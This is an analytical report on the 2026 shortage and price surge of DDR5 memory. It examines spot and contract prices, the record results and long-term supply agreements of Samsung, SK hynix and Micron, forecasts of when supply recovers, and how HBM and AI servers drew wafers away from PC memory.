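Shops were selling finished kits for less than half as much. A kit cost $450 in the US in mid-October, and the cheapest in Akihabara cost under ¥60,000 in early November, which is less than $400 at an illustrative rate of 150 yen to the dollar. Both prices predate 27 November, but the reports from that month describe a weak spot market, so the chips were probably not much cheaper a few weeks earlier. The kits also run faster than the chip in the spot series. Faster chips usually cost more, so comparing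 products of the same speed would widen the gap.

Contract-priced chips probably explain most of it. 蘇 reported that in 2026 manufacturers delivered PC DRAM each quarter in volumes they had agreed with PC makers and module makers. A module maker with such an agreement therefore did not have to pay $60 a chip. DDR4 prices give a rough estimate of what it paid instead. On the spot market in late November, DDR5 cost about 71% as much per gigabit as DDR4. If the same ratio held for contracts, the July price of $24 for an 8 Gb DDR4 chip would correspond to about $34 for a 16 Gb DDR5 chip.

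| Price | Per 16 Gb chip | Sixteen chips or one kit |
|---|---|---|
| Spot chips, 27 November | $60 | $965 |
| Contract chips, July (estimate) | $34 | $542 |
| Contract chips, April (estimate) | $23 | $362 |
| Average US kit, August | $36 | $572 |
| Cheapest US kit, 24 August | $25 | $401 |
| Cheapest US kit, 14 October | $28 | $450 |

The price per chip for the kits is the shop price divided by sixteen, so the module maker must have paid less than that for each chip. The estimated July contract cost comes close to the average US shop price in August, but it is too high for the cheapest kits, whose chips must have been bought from a cheaper source or at an earlier date.

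Older stock could explain that gap. Sixteen chips cost an estimated $362 in April, so a module maker that bought them then could have sold a kit in August for about $400 and still covered the cost of its chips. A four-month delay is plausible because chips pass through several companies before reaching a shop. As cheap stock sells out, the lowest prices should rise even without a new shock, and in Akihabara the number of 32 GB kits under ¥60,000 had fallen to one. Old stock bought on the spot market is a less convincing explanation. The spot price of a DDR5 chip had already passed $30 in November 2025, so chips cheap enough for the October kit would have been almost a year old.

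Cheaper Chinese chips may have contributed too, but probably not much. CXMT, the main Chinese manufacturer, had only about 9% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter. According to Han's July headline, China-made chips were also narrowing the price gap, which most likely means their discount was shrinking. Corsair may use chips from several manufacturers, so the price of its kit doesn't show how much Chinese chips contributed.

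The spot price also calls for caution. A module maker that could sell unlimited chips at $60 would earn more by selling them loose than by building them into $450 kits. Module makers kept building kits, so either only small quantities sold at $60 or supply agreements restricted resale. Sellers were cutting prices in November to clear stock, which suggests that few buyers would pay that much. The $965 is best understood as the cost of sixteen chips to a buyer who needed them that day and had no contract.

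### How a halt would appear in prices

When Samsung paused contract quotes in autumn 2025, the highest spot price for a 16 Gb chip rose from $20 to $33 in little more than a week. Panic buying probably contributed to that jump. By contrast, TrendForce saw price gains weaken from late July 2026.

South Korean export figures do not suggest a sudden squeeze in August either. DRAM chips exported in the first 20 days of the month were worth an average of $92,183 per kilogram, 8% less than in the same period of July, according to Max. The average could have fallen because the product mix changed, since HBM is worth far more per kilogram than ordinary chips.

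Exports were worth about six times as much as a year earlier and about five times as much per kilogram, so their weight must have risen by around 20%. That growth is weak evidence about new orders, because the chips that left South Korea in August were filling orders from earlier months.

German shop prices are the best evidence to the contrary, because they rose faster in August than in July. But retailers probably bought much of their August stock in July, when module prices were reaching record highs, so their August prices may only have been catching up with those earlier increases.

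A brief halt by one manufacturer might also not show up in spot prices, because the small buyers it turned away might place too few extra bids to shift the daily average. Contract prices would be even less useful for detecting it, because TrendForce can only average the prices that buyers and manufacturers agree on, and a customer who never receives a quote has no price to report.

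## What manufacturers and analysts said about stocks and future supply

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron made record profits in the summer of 2026 and told investors that they still could not meet demand for memory. Their results are good evidence of what they shipped and earned, because listed companies face penalties for misreporting these figures, but their forecasts warrant more caution because memory makers gain when buyers expect a shortage.

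### Results for the second and third quarters

The table shows how much of each company's revenue was left as operating profit after production, research and administrative costs. The Samsung figures come from Samsung (2026) and Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). The SK hynix figures come from SK hynix (2026) and Nam's *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (2026). Micron's summer results come from 박's *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (2026), which also gives the growth rates from which its spring results can be calculated.

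| Company | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung (chip division) | April–June | 127.5 trillion won | 70% |
| Samsung (chip division) | July–September | 147.1 trillion won | 72% |
| SK hynix | April–June | 79.3 trillion won | 76% |
| SK hynix | July–September | 104.6 trillion won | 80% |
| Micron | March–May | about $41.5 billion | 80% |
| Micron | June–August | $54.2 billion | 81% |

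Samsung probably earned a higher margin on memory than the table suggests. Its chip division also makes processors and manufactures chips for other companies, and securities analysts think those businesses still lose money, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

Most of the growth came from higher prices. In the third quarter, Samsung's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, rose by a low to mid single-digit percentage and its average DRAM price rose 20%, according to 东方财富网's transcript of the earnings call, which implies that DRAM revenue rose by roughly 22–26%. In the second quarter, SK hynix's DRAM shipments in bits rose by a high single-digit percentage and its average price by about 30%, according to Dolphin Research's *SK hynix (Trans): LTAs include deposits* (2026).

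SK hynix also sold much more DDR5 for servers in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026) in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. Some of these sales must have filled orders placed before August, so they do not rule out a short pause in new orders, though a long halt would be hard to reconcile with those sales.

All three companies said they had orders they could not fill. Micron told investors in June that demand for DRAM and flash significantly exceeded supply, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*. Han (2026) reported in *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* that by the end of June, shortages had spread from HBM and expensive DRAM to almost every kind of memory.

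Samsung was more specific in July, saying that demand it could not meet in 2026 was being pushed into 2027 and would add to that year's shortage, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics* (2026). This is plausible for a data centre that opens late because it lacks memory, but less so for a PC maker that has cancelled a model. Samsung did not distinguish between the two cases in its statement.

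### Long-term agreements and sold-out capacity

In early August DigiTimes reported that manufacturers had finished much of their negotiation over 2027 capacity. By 26 August, PCGamesN's *RAM prices will stay high* (2026) was citing DigiTimes for the stronger claim that all three large makers had sold their entire 2027 output of DRAM and HBM.

The companies' statements suggest that the deals were less complete than that. SK hynix was still negotiating volumes and prices for its 2027 HBM on 29 July, and did not announce the end of those talks until 28 October. Micron had contracts for most, but not all, of its 2027 HBM at the end of September. In August the manufacturers had probably promised much of their 2027 output without settling every price.

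In October, SK hynix said its DRAM and HBM were in effect sold out until 2029, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company was counting volumes still under negotiation as well as those in signed agreements. The signed agreements, with 14 customers, covered a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

*SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* (박, 2026) reports that the company plans to keep roughly that share under contract and use the rest flexibly as the market changes. "Sold out" therefore means that SK hynix expects to sell everything it makes. It has not committed all of that output to particular customers, and it could still offer some of its 2028 output to a new customer who paid enough.

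By the end of July, Samsung had signed five large data-centre customers to five-year contracts renewed annually and had collected about a quarter of the agreed upfront payments, according to The Investor's *Chipmaker posts record earnings as customers rush for long-term supply deals* (2026). Money Today (2026) reported that the contracts also set minimum prices. By late October, Samsung had signed ten customers and was negotiating with ten more, including phone and car companies.

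Micron's terms are the best documented. Its 16 agreements run from 2026 to 2030 and are "take-or-pay", so customers must pay for the agreed volume even if they no longer want it, according to Fortune (2026). Customers had put up $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are payment guarantees from banks. Prices can move between a floor and a ceiling that Micron set near market prices in the second quarter of 2026. The agreements covered only 20% of its DRAM supply, according to *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026), an article for the hardware review site Gamers Nexus.

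| Maker | Signed agreements | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 5 in July, 10 in October | Target of 60–70% of 2030 capacity |
| SK hynix | About 10 in July, 14 in October | Over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity |
| Micron | 16 in June | 20% of DRAM supply |

Capacity could be sold out despite these seemingly modest shares, because a new buyer also has to compete with regular customers who have no long-term agreement. For example, a hypothetical manufacturer makes 100 units of DDR5 a month and has promised 55 of them under long-term agreements. Its other regular customers want 60 units but can have only 45. To accept a new order for two units, the manufacturer would have to take them from a customer who is already short.

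Customers with agreements also compete for the uncommitted units. According to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 장기공급계약 10곳 완료…추가 10곳 협상 중"*, Samsung said in October that some of these customers had asked for more than their contracts provided and that it had little to spare. The manufacturer also cannot make more that month, because chips take months to make.

However, the largest commitments are mostly for later years. SK hynix's figure of over 50% applies to 2027 and 2028, and Samsung's target applies to 2030. A buyer who couldn't get DDR5 in August 2026 was more likely to have missed out because of that quarter's allocation than because of a five-year contract.

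### The charge that manufacturers hold back supply

Burke and colleagues blame the manufacturers for the high prices. Consumers used to benefit from low prices in the slump that followed each boom. Now, they argue, the manufacturers are committing 50–70% of their output to between five and 16 large customers each, for three to five years. Continued AI demand could keep supply just tight enough to hold prices up, and the usual slump might never come.

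The article reports that Samsung told investors it hoped long-term business would make its earnings more stable than in past cycles. It also quotes JP Morgan as saying that the long-term agreements "dramatically decrease the flexibility" of manufacturers to supply consumer goods.

Micron's results support part of this complaint. The company had an 88% margin on consumer memory, yet its client business, which sells memory for PCs, was the only unit to ship less than in the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Since consumer memory was so profitable, the more likely reason for the drop is that Micron gave other customers priority.

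In 2005 Samsung and Hynix, now SK hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002, and agreed to fines of $300 million and $185 million. A later lawsuit accused Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of jointly restricting supply in 2016 and 2017. A US appeals court upheld its dismissal in 2022 because each company could have had its own reasons for similar decisions. Anyone suing over the 2026 shortage in a US court would probably have to show that the companies had agreed to limit supply, not just that prices were high and contracts were similar.

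#### Factory use

Samsung reported 100% utilization of its memory lines from January to September 2026 in its quarterly report, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*. This is strong evidence that Samsung did not cut production when DDR5 was scarcest, because limiting production to raise prices should have left some of its machines idle.

The figure measures the share of available hours that Samsung's lines ran. It does not show whether Samsung should have built more lines, or whether it used its existing lines for the products consumers wanted, since a factory that makes only server memory can also report 100%.

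#### Investment

Samsung's investment in the second quarter was 31.5% below analysts' expectations, according to S&P Global (2026), but the company then increased it by 12.2 trillion won to 29 trillion in the third quarter. Samsung planned to invest 84.4 trillion won in 2026, about 60% more than in 2025, and 76.8 trillion of that was for chips. The chip total includes a factory in Texas that will make processors for other companies, so not all of the increase goes toward memory production.

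The companies are investing large sums, but these are small relative to their earnings. Over the first nine months of 2026, Samsung invested 52.8 trillion won in its chip division, about 15% of the division's revenue. SK hynix planned to invest somewhat under 50 trillion won during the year and to give shareholders about 100 trillion. Critics can fairly ask why SK hynix would pay out twice as much as it invests when it expects a shortage until 2030.

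Samsung says that more money cannot shorten construction. A new factory takes more than three and a half years from the start of construction to produce its first wafers, so extra spending in 2026 would not have helped buyers that August, though it could help those who need memory in 2030. Both Korean companies plan to construct buildings early and install machines only as demand appears. This protects them from another glut and also lets them hold back future capacity if prices start to fall.

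#### Stocks of unsold chips

A manufacturer can run its factories at full speed and still build up stocks, and it might gain by selling later if it expected prices to rise. TrendForce described inventories as critically low in November 2025. The evidence on stocks for the summer of 2026 is only indirect and comes mainly from shipments.

Samsung expected its DRAM shipments to grow by about 15–20% in the fourth quarter. SK hynix forecast growth in the mid-20s percent, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"* (박, 2026). These are large increases for companies that had just said they could not meet demand. The extra shipments could come from new machines, finer processes or chips already in stock.

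New production is a good explanation for SK hynix's rise in shipments, because the company was moving more output to its latest process and expected its new Cheongju factory to reach full capacity by the end of the year. Samsung's rise is harder to explain, since its existing lines were already running continuously. Some stock would be normal even if neither company wanted to raise prices. SK hynix, for example, had said in July that some of its more valuable products would ship later than planned. The rise in shipments alone does not show whether either company had held DDR5 back, but a breakdown of finished chips by product would.

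#### The manufacturers' reply

SK hynix told investors in July that it manages supply by weighing long-term customer relationships and conditions in each market, not for short-term prices or profit. According to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, the company added in October that building more factories would not increase supply proportionally, because advanced products need more production steps and finer processes now yield smaller gains. Samsung said that it would keep enough capacity available to serve customers without long-term agreements.

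The evidence fits this reply better than a deliberate cut in output, since factories ran at capacity and shipments rose. The complaint that manufacturers moved supply away from consumers is much better supported, and the companies hardly dispute it. Samsung told investors that it planned to increase the share of HBM, server DRAM and SSDs in its sales.

It is less clear whether long-term agreements will end cheap memory. Suppose demand falls from 100 units to 80 while contracts still commit customers to 60. Manufacturers would then have 40 units left to sell to buyers who need only 20, so prices outside the contracts could fall further than in an ordinary slump. Consumers would benefit unless manufacturers cut production, which SK hynix could do under its plan to adjust uncommitted capacity to the market.

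### Whether buyers order more than they need

Orders are a poor measure of need during a shortage. In November 2025, cloud providers were receiving 70% of what they ordered. A buyer that expects that share and needs 100 modules has a reason to order 143. If every customer does the same, orders exceed real demand by 43%, and the excess disappears as soon as buyers expect to receive their full orders.

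SK hynix said that customers were requesting more than twice what it could supply, one of the most quoted figures of the autumn. 권 and 박 report the statement as an answer about HBM, while 董's headline applies it to demand in general. It is therefore weak evidence about DDR5. Even for HBM, customers aren't committed to buying what they request until they sign a contract.

Deposits make false orders more expensive, which is one reason SK hynix gives for requiring them. Micron's $22 billion in deposits and guarantees equals only about five weeks of its revenue at the summer rate, but customers who commit that much almost certainly intend to take the memory, though they could still be wrong about how much they will need in 2029.

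#### The fall in chip shares in July

SK hynix shares fell sharply on 13 July, three days after the company listed in the United States, as investors took profits, according to Ansari and Garg (2026). Samsung and SK hynix shares fell again at the end of the month, in the same week that both companies reported record profits. Fortune reported that investors worried about the cost of the companies' expansion plans and about competition from China. They feared that the industry would build too much.

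Second-quarter results also showed signs of weakness. SK hynix's revenue from ordinary DRAM was 9.7% below analysts' expectations, with both shipments and prices softer, according to S&P Global. SK hynix blamed delayed shipments and a change in its product mix. Samsung's DRAM prices rose 42%, less than the 48% forecast in Morningstar's *Samsung*. Morningstar suspected that long-term agreements had held the average down.

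If that explanation is right, a smaller price rise does not necessarily mean weaker demand. SK hynix's president, Song Hyun-jong, told investors that large technology companies were still buying more memory because they lacked computing capacity, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can SK hynix Quell the 'AI Bubble' With Record Results?* (2026). The shares later regained some favour with investors, and SK hynix rose almost 11% on the day of its October results. Share price swings like these reflect investors' expectations about future profits, so they are poor evidence of how many DDR5 orders were real in August.

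#### TrendForce's November cut

In November, some Chinese cloud providers reduced their orders for server DRAM outside long-term agreements, and North American companies bought the memory instead, according to 권's article that month on the 2027 market. SK hynix had predicted this pattern a month earlier, saying that when one group of AI investors cut back, others bought more, according to Edaily's *AI수요 충분히 견조…2030년까지 메모리 공급 부족* (2026).

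The episode supports SK hynix's claim for DRAM, at least for a few weeks. It also shows that orders without a long-term commitment can disappear quickly. If the North American companies had been short of money or electricity at the time, the same cuts would have left manufacturers with unsold server memory.

On 25 November TrendForce lowered its forecast for worldwide DRAM revenue in 2027 to about $1.15 trillion, which would still be 69% more than in 2026. But much of that growth has already happened. A 69% rise implies revenue of about $680 billion in 2026, and TrendForce's quarterly figures add up to about $444 billion for the first nine months. That leaves about $236 billion for the fourth quarter. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $945 billion, so quarterly revenue in 2027 would have to average only about 22% more than in the fourth quarter of 2026 to meet the forecast.

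Growth of 22% could come from larger shipments without a further rise in the average price, so the forecast fits TrendForce's view that contract prices may level off in the second half of 2027. The forecast does not predict a collapse in orders, and it gives little support to the idea that most of the demand was false.

A larger risk is that AI companies run short of money. In November Elon Musk warned that delays in opening data centres could force the industry to find hundreds of billions of dollars more in working capital. Kim Yong-kwan, a president in Samsung's chip division, said in response to worries about smaller cloud companies specialising in AI that they made up only about 8% of the market. That eases concern about them, but not about the big companies, whose orders matter far more to Samsung.

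### Forecasts of when supply recovers

Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) reports Micron's forecast that supply will be even tighter in 2027 and 2028. The other forecasts in the table come from earnings calls, TrendForce and Morningstar's *Samsung Electronics* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morningstar | July | Memory price rises will slow | Sells research to investors |
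| Micron | September | Supply even tighter in 2027 and 2028 | Sells memory |
| SK hynix | October | Shortage until 2030 | Sells memory and is negotiating longer contracts |
| Samsung | October | Supply still tight in 2028 | Sells memory and is negotiating with ten more customers |
| TrendForce | November | DRAM short in 2027, prices perhaps flat in the second half | Sells research to the memory industry |

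The companies that sell memory forecast the longest shortages. SK hynix forecasts the longest, until 2030, and it would benefit directly if customers believed it, because buyers who expect scarcity until then have a good reason to sign five-year contracts. In August, its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, gave the same date but said that nobody knew exactly how long the shortage would last, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of* (2026).

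Samsung said it based its 2028 forecast on the views of various market research firms, so the forecast is not independent of theirs. Those firms in turn rely on manufacturers for much of what they know about factory plans. Agreement among these forecasters is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their forecasts were independent.

The supply forecasts nevertheless have a solid basis. A factory begun in August 2026 would produce its first wafers in early 2030 if it took Samsung's three and a half years. Factories already under construction, such as SK hynix's at Yongin, will add supply sooner. Manufacturers can also raise output at existing plants, as their fourth-quarter guidance implies, so buyers could see some relief well before 2030.

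Demand is much harder to predict. SK hynix expects cloud providers to increase investment by more than 60% in 2027, and expects the DRAM demand that the industry can meet to grow by about 25%. The two figures are not directly comparable because investment is measured in dollars, and cloud providers will spend some of the increase on paying more for each gigabyte.

The last boom ended in 2022 because demand weakened, long before any factory begun at its height could have opened.

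## Why AI servers drew DDR5 away from other buyers

AI servers use both DDR5 and HBM, and making HBM takes up wafers that could otherwise become DDR5. When supply ran short, cloud providers could outbid PC makers for what was left. By the summer of 2026, a wafer of DDR5 was probably earning manufacturers more than a wafer of HBM, which many accounts treat as the only cause of the shortage.

### The memory inside an AI server

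NVIDIA designs most of the processors used for AI. It says its DGX B300, a server with eight of them, has 2.1 TB of HBM and 2 TB of system memory, expandable to 4 TB. Supermicro's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture Solutions* (2025) describes a similar server with 32 slots for DDR5 modules, which takes up to 4 TB at full speed or 8 TB at a lower speed. The average PC has 16 GB, based on Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2026), so even the basic DGX B300 has as much system memory as about 125 PCs.

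The largest AI systems fill a rack, a cabinet of servers wired together to work as one machine. NVIDIA's rival AMD says the 18 ordinary processors in its Helios rack share up to 36 TB of DDR5. That is enough for 2,250 PCs with 16 GB each.

NVIDIA's own racks use low-power DRAM, first developed for phones, for the same job. Micron's low-power server modules use a third as much power as DDR modules. NVIDIA lists 54 TB of low-power DRAM in the new Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. The older GB300 rack has about 17 TB, calculated by subtracting the HBM from the 37 TB of total fast memory that NVIDIA lists.

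| System | AI processors | HBM | DDR5 | Low-power DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DGX B300 (server) | 8 | 2.1 TB | 2–4 TB | None listed |
| NVIDIA GB300 (rack) | 72 | 20 TB | None listed | About 17 TB |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 (rack) | 72 | 20.7 TB | None listed | 54 TB |
| AMD Helios (rack) | 72 | 31 TB | Up to 36 TB | None listed |

Buyers of AI server racks that use low-power DRAM instead of DDR5 still compete with DDR5 buyers for wafers. Micron makes both types of memory on its newest process, according to its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), so it has to divide wafers between them.

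NVIDIA's newer rack has almost the same amount of HBM as the older one, but roughly three times as much other memory. Most of the added memory therefore takes wafers from DDR5, with each gigabyte displacing about one gigabyte of DDR5.

Some of these figures are maximums. A buyer can install less DDR5 than a server has room for, and high prices are a good reason to do so.

### Why AI agents need ordinary servers too

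Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. In the simplest case, a user asks a question and the AI processors generate a reply. An AI agent uses the same kind of model to carry out a task in many steps. It might search a database, write a program, run it and correct the errors. The AI processors run the model, but the database and the program run on ordinary processors, which mostly use DDR5.

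Inference also produces intermediate data that the model needs for the rest of a conversation. In long conversations this data can outgrow the HBM, so the system moves some of it to ordinary memory or to SSDs. In NVIDIA's newest racks, the ordinary processors route this data, schedule the work and manage the agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

Some inference machines use DDR5 without HBM. NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPX rack relies on small amounts of very fast memory built into its processors, and Micron told investors in March 2026 that the rack also takes up to 12 TB of DDR5.

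Micron attributed the strong demand for traditional servers to work started by AI agents and to companies replacing old machines. It expected the number of servers sold to grow by a low-teens percentage in 2026, after high-teens growth in 2025. New servers also tend to have more memory than the ones they replace. For example, if 12% more servers each had 15% more memory, they would need 29% more DRAM. Micron expected industry-wide DRAM shipments to grow by only a little over 20%.

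It is hard to tell how much of this demand comes from agents, because Micron did not separate it from the demand for replacing old servers. Some of those replacements would have happened without AI.

The total for data centres is better established. HBM and RDIMMs together make up 51% of the DRAM bits supplied in 2026, according to TrendForce estimates in Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). Micron likewise expected data centres to account for more than half of demand for the first time. TrendForce's figure leaves out the low-power DRAM in NVIDIA's racks, so it probably understates servers' share.

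### Why HBM uses so many wafers

An HBM chip needs room for vertical electrodes and many more data connections, so it is larger than a DDR5 chip of the same capacity, and fewer gigabytes fit on each wafer. The manufacturer then stacks the chips, and a single bad chip or connection can ruin the whole stack. If each chip has a 99% chance of surviving the process, about 89% of twelve-chip stacks and 85% of sixteen-chip stacks will work.

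These losses multiply. Suppose HBM needs 1.8 times as much chip area per gigabyte as DDR5, its larger and more complex chips have 75% of DDR5's yield, and 80% of the stacks work. Each working gigabyte of HBM would then need 1.8 ÷ (0.75 × 0.80) = 3 times as much wafer area as DDR5. The three inputs are invented, but the result matches the ratio Micron reports.

The industry calls this figure the trade ratio. In December 2025 Micron told investors that HBM had a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5" and that the ratio would increase with each new generation. By May 2026 Micron executive Manish Bhatia was putting it at more than three, as Otto (2026) reported in *Micron*. Micron is a good source for the ratio because it knows it from its own factories.

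For example, a factory that makes one unit of DDR5 from each of its 100 monthly wafers might move 20 of those wafers to HBM.

| Output | All DDR5 | 20 wafers to HBM, ratio of 3 | 20 wafers to HBM, ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| HBM | 0 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 86.7 | 85 |

If a gigabyte of HBM uses three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DDR5, moving a fifth of the wafers from DDR5 to HBM cuts DDR5 output by 20% and total output by about 13%. HBM then makes up only 8% of the gigabytes produced, so statistics that count bits greatly understate its effect on supply.

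A higher ratio reduces DDR5 output more when HBM customers have ordered a fixed amount. To make the same 6.7 units of HBM at a ratio of 4, the factory would need about 27 wafers instead of 20, and DDR5 output would fall to 73.

If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per terabyte as DDR5, the 20.7 TB of HBM in a Vera Rubin rack uses as much area as 62 TB of DDR5. If low-power DRAM needs about the same area as DDR5, the whole rack uses enough wafer area for 116 TB of DDR5, or the memory of roughly 7,300 PCs. HBM makes up 28% of the rack's memory but uses 53% of the wafer area.

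SK hynix has moved further towards HBM than its rivals. HBM made up nearly 30% of its DRAM output in 2025 and might make up 40% by 2027, according to Borecraft's *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends* (2026), a blog post that cites the South Korean outlet The Bell. If those percentages refer to wafers and the total stays the same, the share left for its other DRAM would fall from about 70% to 60%, which is about 14% fewer wafers.

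In practice, manufacturers have added some wafers and moved to finer processes, and total DRAM shipments are still growing. HBM has therefore slowed the growth of DDR5 supply, but the trade ratio doesn't show that the world is producing less DDR5 than before.

### What cloud providers can pay

TrendForce estimated in late August that large cloud providers' capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and servers, would grow by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027. It expected DRAM and NAND flash to take 47% of that spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%*, 2026).

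The percentages include flash as well as DDR5. They must also include HBM, because TrendForce gives rising HBM prices as a reason for the higher share in 2027, as 高 (2026) reported in *記憶體合約價飆升 預估明年占主要CSP資本支出比重高達68%*. Cloud providers get most of their HBM inside finished AI processors, so part of the 47% is money they pay to NVIDIA and other chip designers, who pass it on to memory makers.

Higher prices explain much of the 47%. Contract prices for server DRAM rose by about 64% in the second half of 2025, and TrendForce expected them to rise by about another 270% over 2026. Together, the two increases would make the same module about six times as expensive as in mid-2025.

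Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Borecraft. If memory took 47% of that, it would cost them about $340 billion. TrendForce's group of cloud providers may be larger.

The estimate for 2027 is harder to accept because it implies that spending on memory would more than double while spending on processors, buildings, power and networks together would fall by 9%. If cloud providers invested 100 units in 2025, TrendForce's growth rates give 198 units in 2026 (93 for memory and 105 for everything else) and 297 in 2027 (202 for memory and 95 for everything else).

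That could happen if HBM prices rose as steeply as TrendForce thought possible, but it would be strange during a construction boom. TrendForce's lower November forecast for DRAM revenue is another reason to think 68% is too high, so the figure for 2026 is a better guide.

#### Why a price rise hurts PC makers more

Cloud providers kept buying because memory makes up a smaller share of the price of an AI server than of a PC. At the estimated July contract price of $34 for a 16 Gb chip, the chips for a 16 GB PC cost $272, and those for 2 TB of DDR5 in an AI server cost $34,000. Suppose the PC sells for $800 and the AI server for $400,000. If DDR5 prices rise by another 50%, covering the increase would raise the PC's price by 17% but the server's by only about 4%.

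A cloud provider would also lose more than a PC maker by going without the memory. An AI server can't run without its $34,000 of DDR5, so the other $366,000 of equipment would earn nothing. A PC maker can sell a cheaper model with less memory or make fewer PCs.

Spending plans in the spring of 2026 fit this explanation, as Microsoft and Meta both increased their budgets when components became more expensive. Borecraft reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of planned investment to those higher prices, and that Meta raised its budget to $125–145 billion partly because of them. Memory was probably the main cause, but both companies cited component prices in general.

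Even so, cloud providers can't ignore a cost that takes nearly half of their investment. TrendForce expects that some will raise their budgets again and that others will put less memory in each system. According to 高, they could choose smaller RDIMMs, order future AI processors with less HBM, or try chips with a model built permanently into the circuits. Each of these would free some wafers for other buyers.

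### Did HBM alone cause the shortage?

Borecraft writes that "Every wafer going to HBM is a wafer not going to commodity memory." That is true of any single wafer, and the trade ratio makes the loss of DDR5 considerable. The shortage is usually attributed to manufacturers abandoning DDR5 for the more profitable HBM, but HBM alone can't explain when the shortage began or why DDR5 became so profitable.

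Manufacturers were already using much of their factory space for HBM in 2024, yet TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to fall in early 2025. If HBM production had been enough to cause a shortage, prices should have been rising by then.

The change in 2025 came from demand. In December Micron told investors that customers' plans for AI data centres had sharply raised forecasts for memory and storage "over the last few months". It described HBM as a further strain on supply. Flash storage also became scarce, although it is made on different equipment from HBM, which is evidence that HBM production was not the only cause.

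#### Profit on HBM and DDR5

Micron's results show how quickly ordinary memory caught up with HBM in profitability. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. Micron's cloud unit sells HBM and other memory for large data centres, while its mobile and PC unit sells no HBM.

| Micron unit | Gross margin, September–November 2025 | Gross margin, December 2025–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
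| Cloud memory | 66% | 74% |
| Core data centre | 51% | 74% |
| Mobile and PC | 54% | 79% |
| Automotive and embedded | 45% | 68% |

The mobile and PC unit overtook the cloud unit within a single quarter. These units sell flash as well as DRAM, so this is not a pure comparison of HBM and DDR5. But a company did not need HBM to make very high profits in 2026. CXMT, which sells mostly ordinary DRAM, had a gross margin of 87% in the second quarter, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026).

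HBM prices did not keep pace with server DDR5 prices because they were fixed in advance. By December 2025 Micron had agreed the price and volume of all its 2026 HBM supply. TrendForce's figures show no change in contract prices for HBM4, the newest generation, from the second quarter to the fourth. Server DDR5 prices rose by 93–98% in the first quarter and 53–58% in the second, and TrendForce estimated a rise of 13–18% in the third.

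In 2025 HBM sold for about five times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, by Gartner's estimate. A wafer yields only a third as many gigabytes of HBM, so an HBM wafer brought in 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, times as much revenue as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. The table gives a rough estimate of how wafer revenue changed after that, assuming that HBM prices stayed flat and DDR5 prices rose by the midpoints of TrendForce's ranges.

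| Period | Revenue from a DDR5 wafer (2025 = 1) | Revenue from an HBM wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

On these assumptions, DDR5's revenue per wafer overtook HBM's early in 2026 and was twice as high by the summer. HBM4 probably sells for more than the HBM sold in 2025, so the real gap may be smaller. But HBM would have had to sell for more than ten times the 2025 price of ordinary DRAM to match DDR5 in the third quarter. HBM costs more to stack and test, so comparing profit instead of revenue would favour DDR5 even more.

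#### SK hynix's position

SK hynix was the company most committed to HBM, but this focus slowed the growth of its ordinary DRAM business, and Samsung and Micron benefited more from the price rises, according to Han (2026) in *DRAM price surge lifts Samsung and Micron as SK Hynix loses share*. This suggests that HBM was no longer the better product. SK hynix's share of DRAM revenue had shrunk by the second quarter of 2026 and partly recovered in the third, when the company sold much more DDR5 for servers.

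The high price of DDR5 did give SK hynix leverage to raise HBM4 prices, as Li (2026) reported in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox*. A manufacturer that can earn more from DDR5 has a credible reason to refuse an HBM order at the old price, and AI processors that need HBM can't use DDR5 in its place. Suppliers were already renegotiating HBM contracts at the start of July, according to Lee (2026) in *Memory price relief for PC brands is expected to be temporary*.

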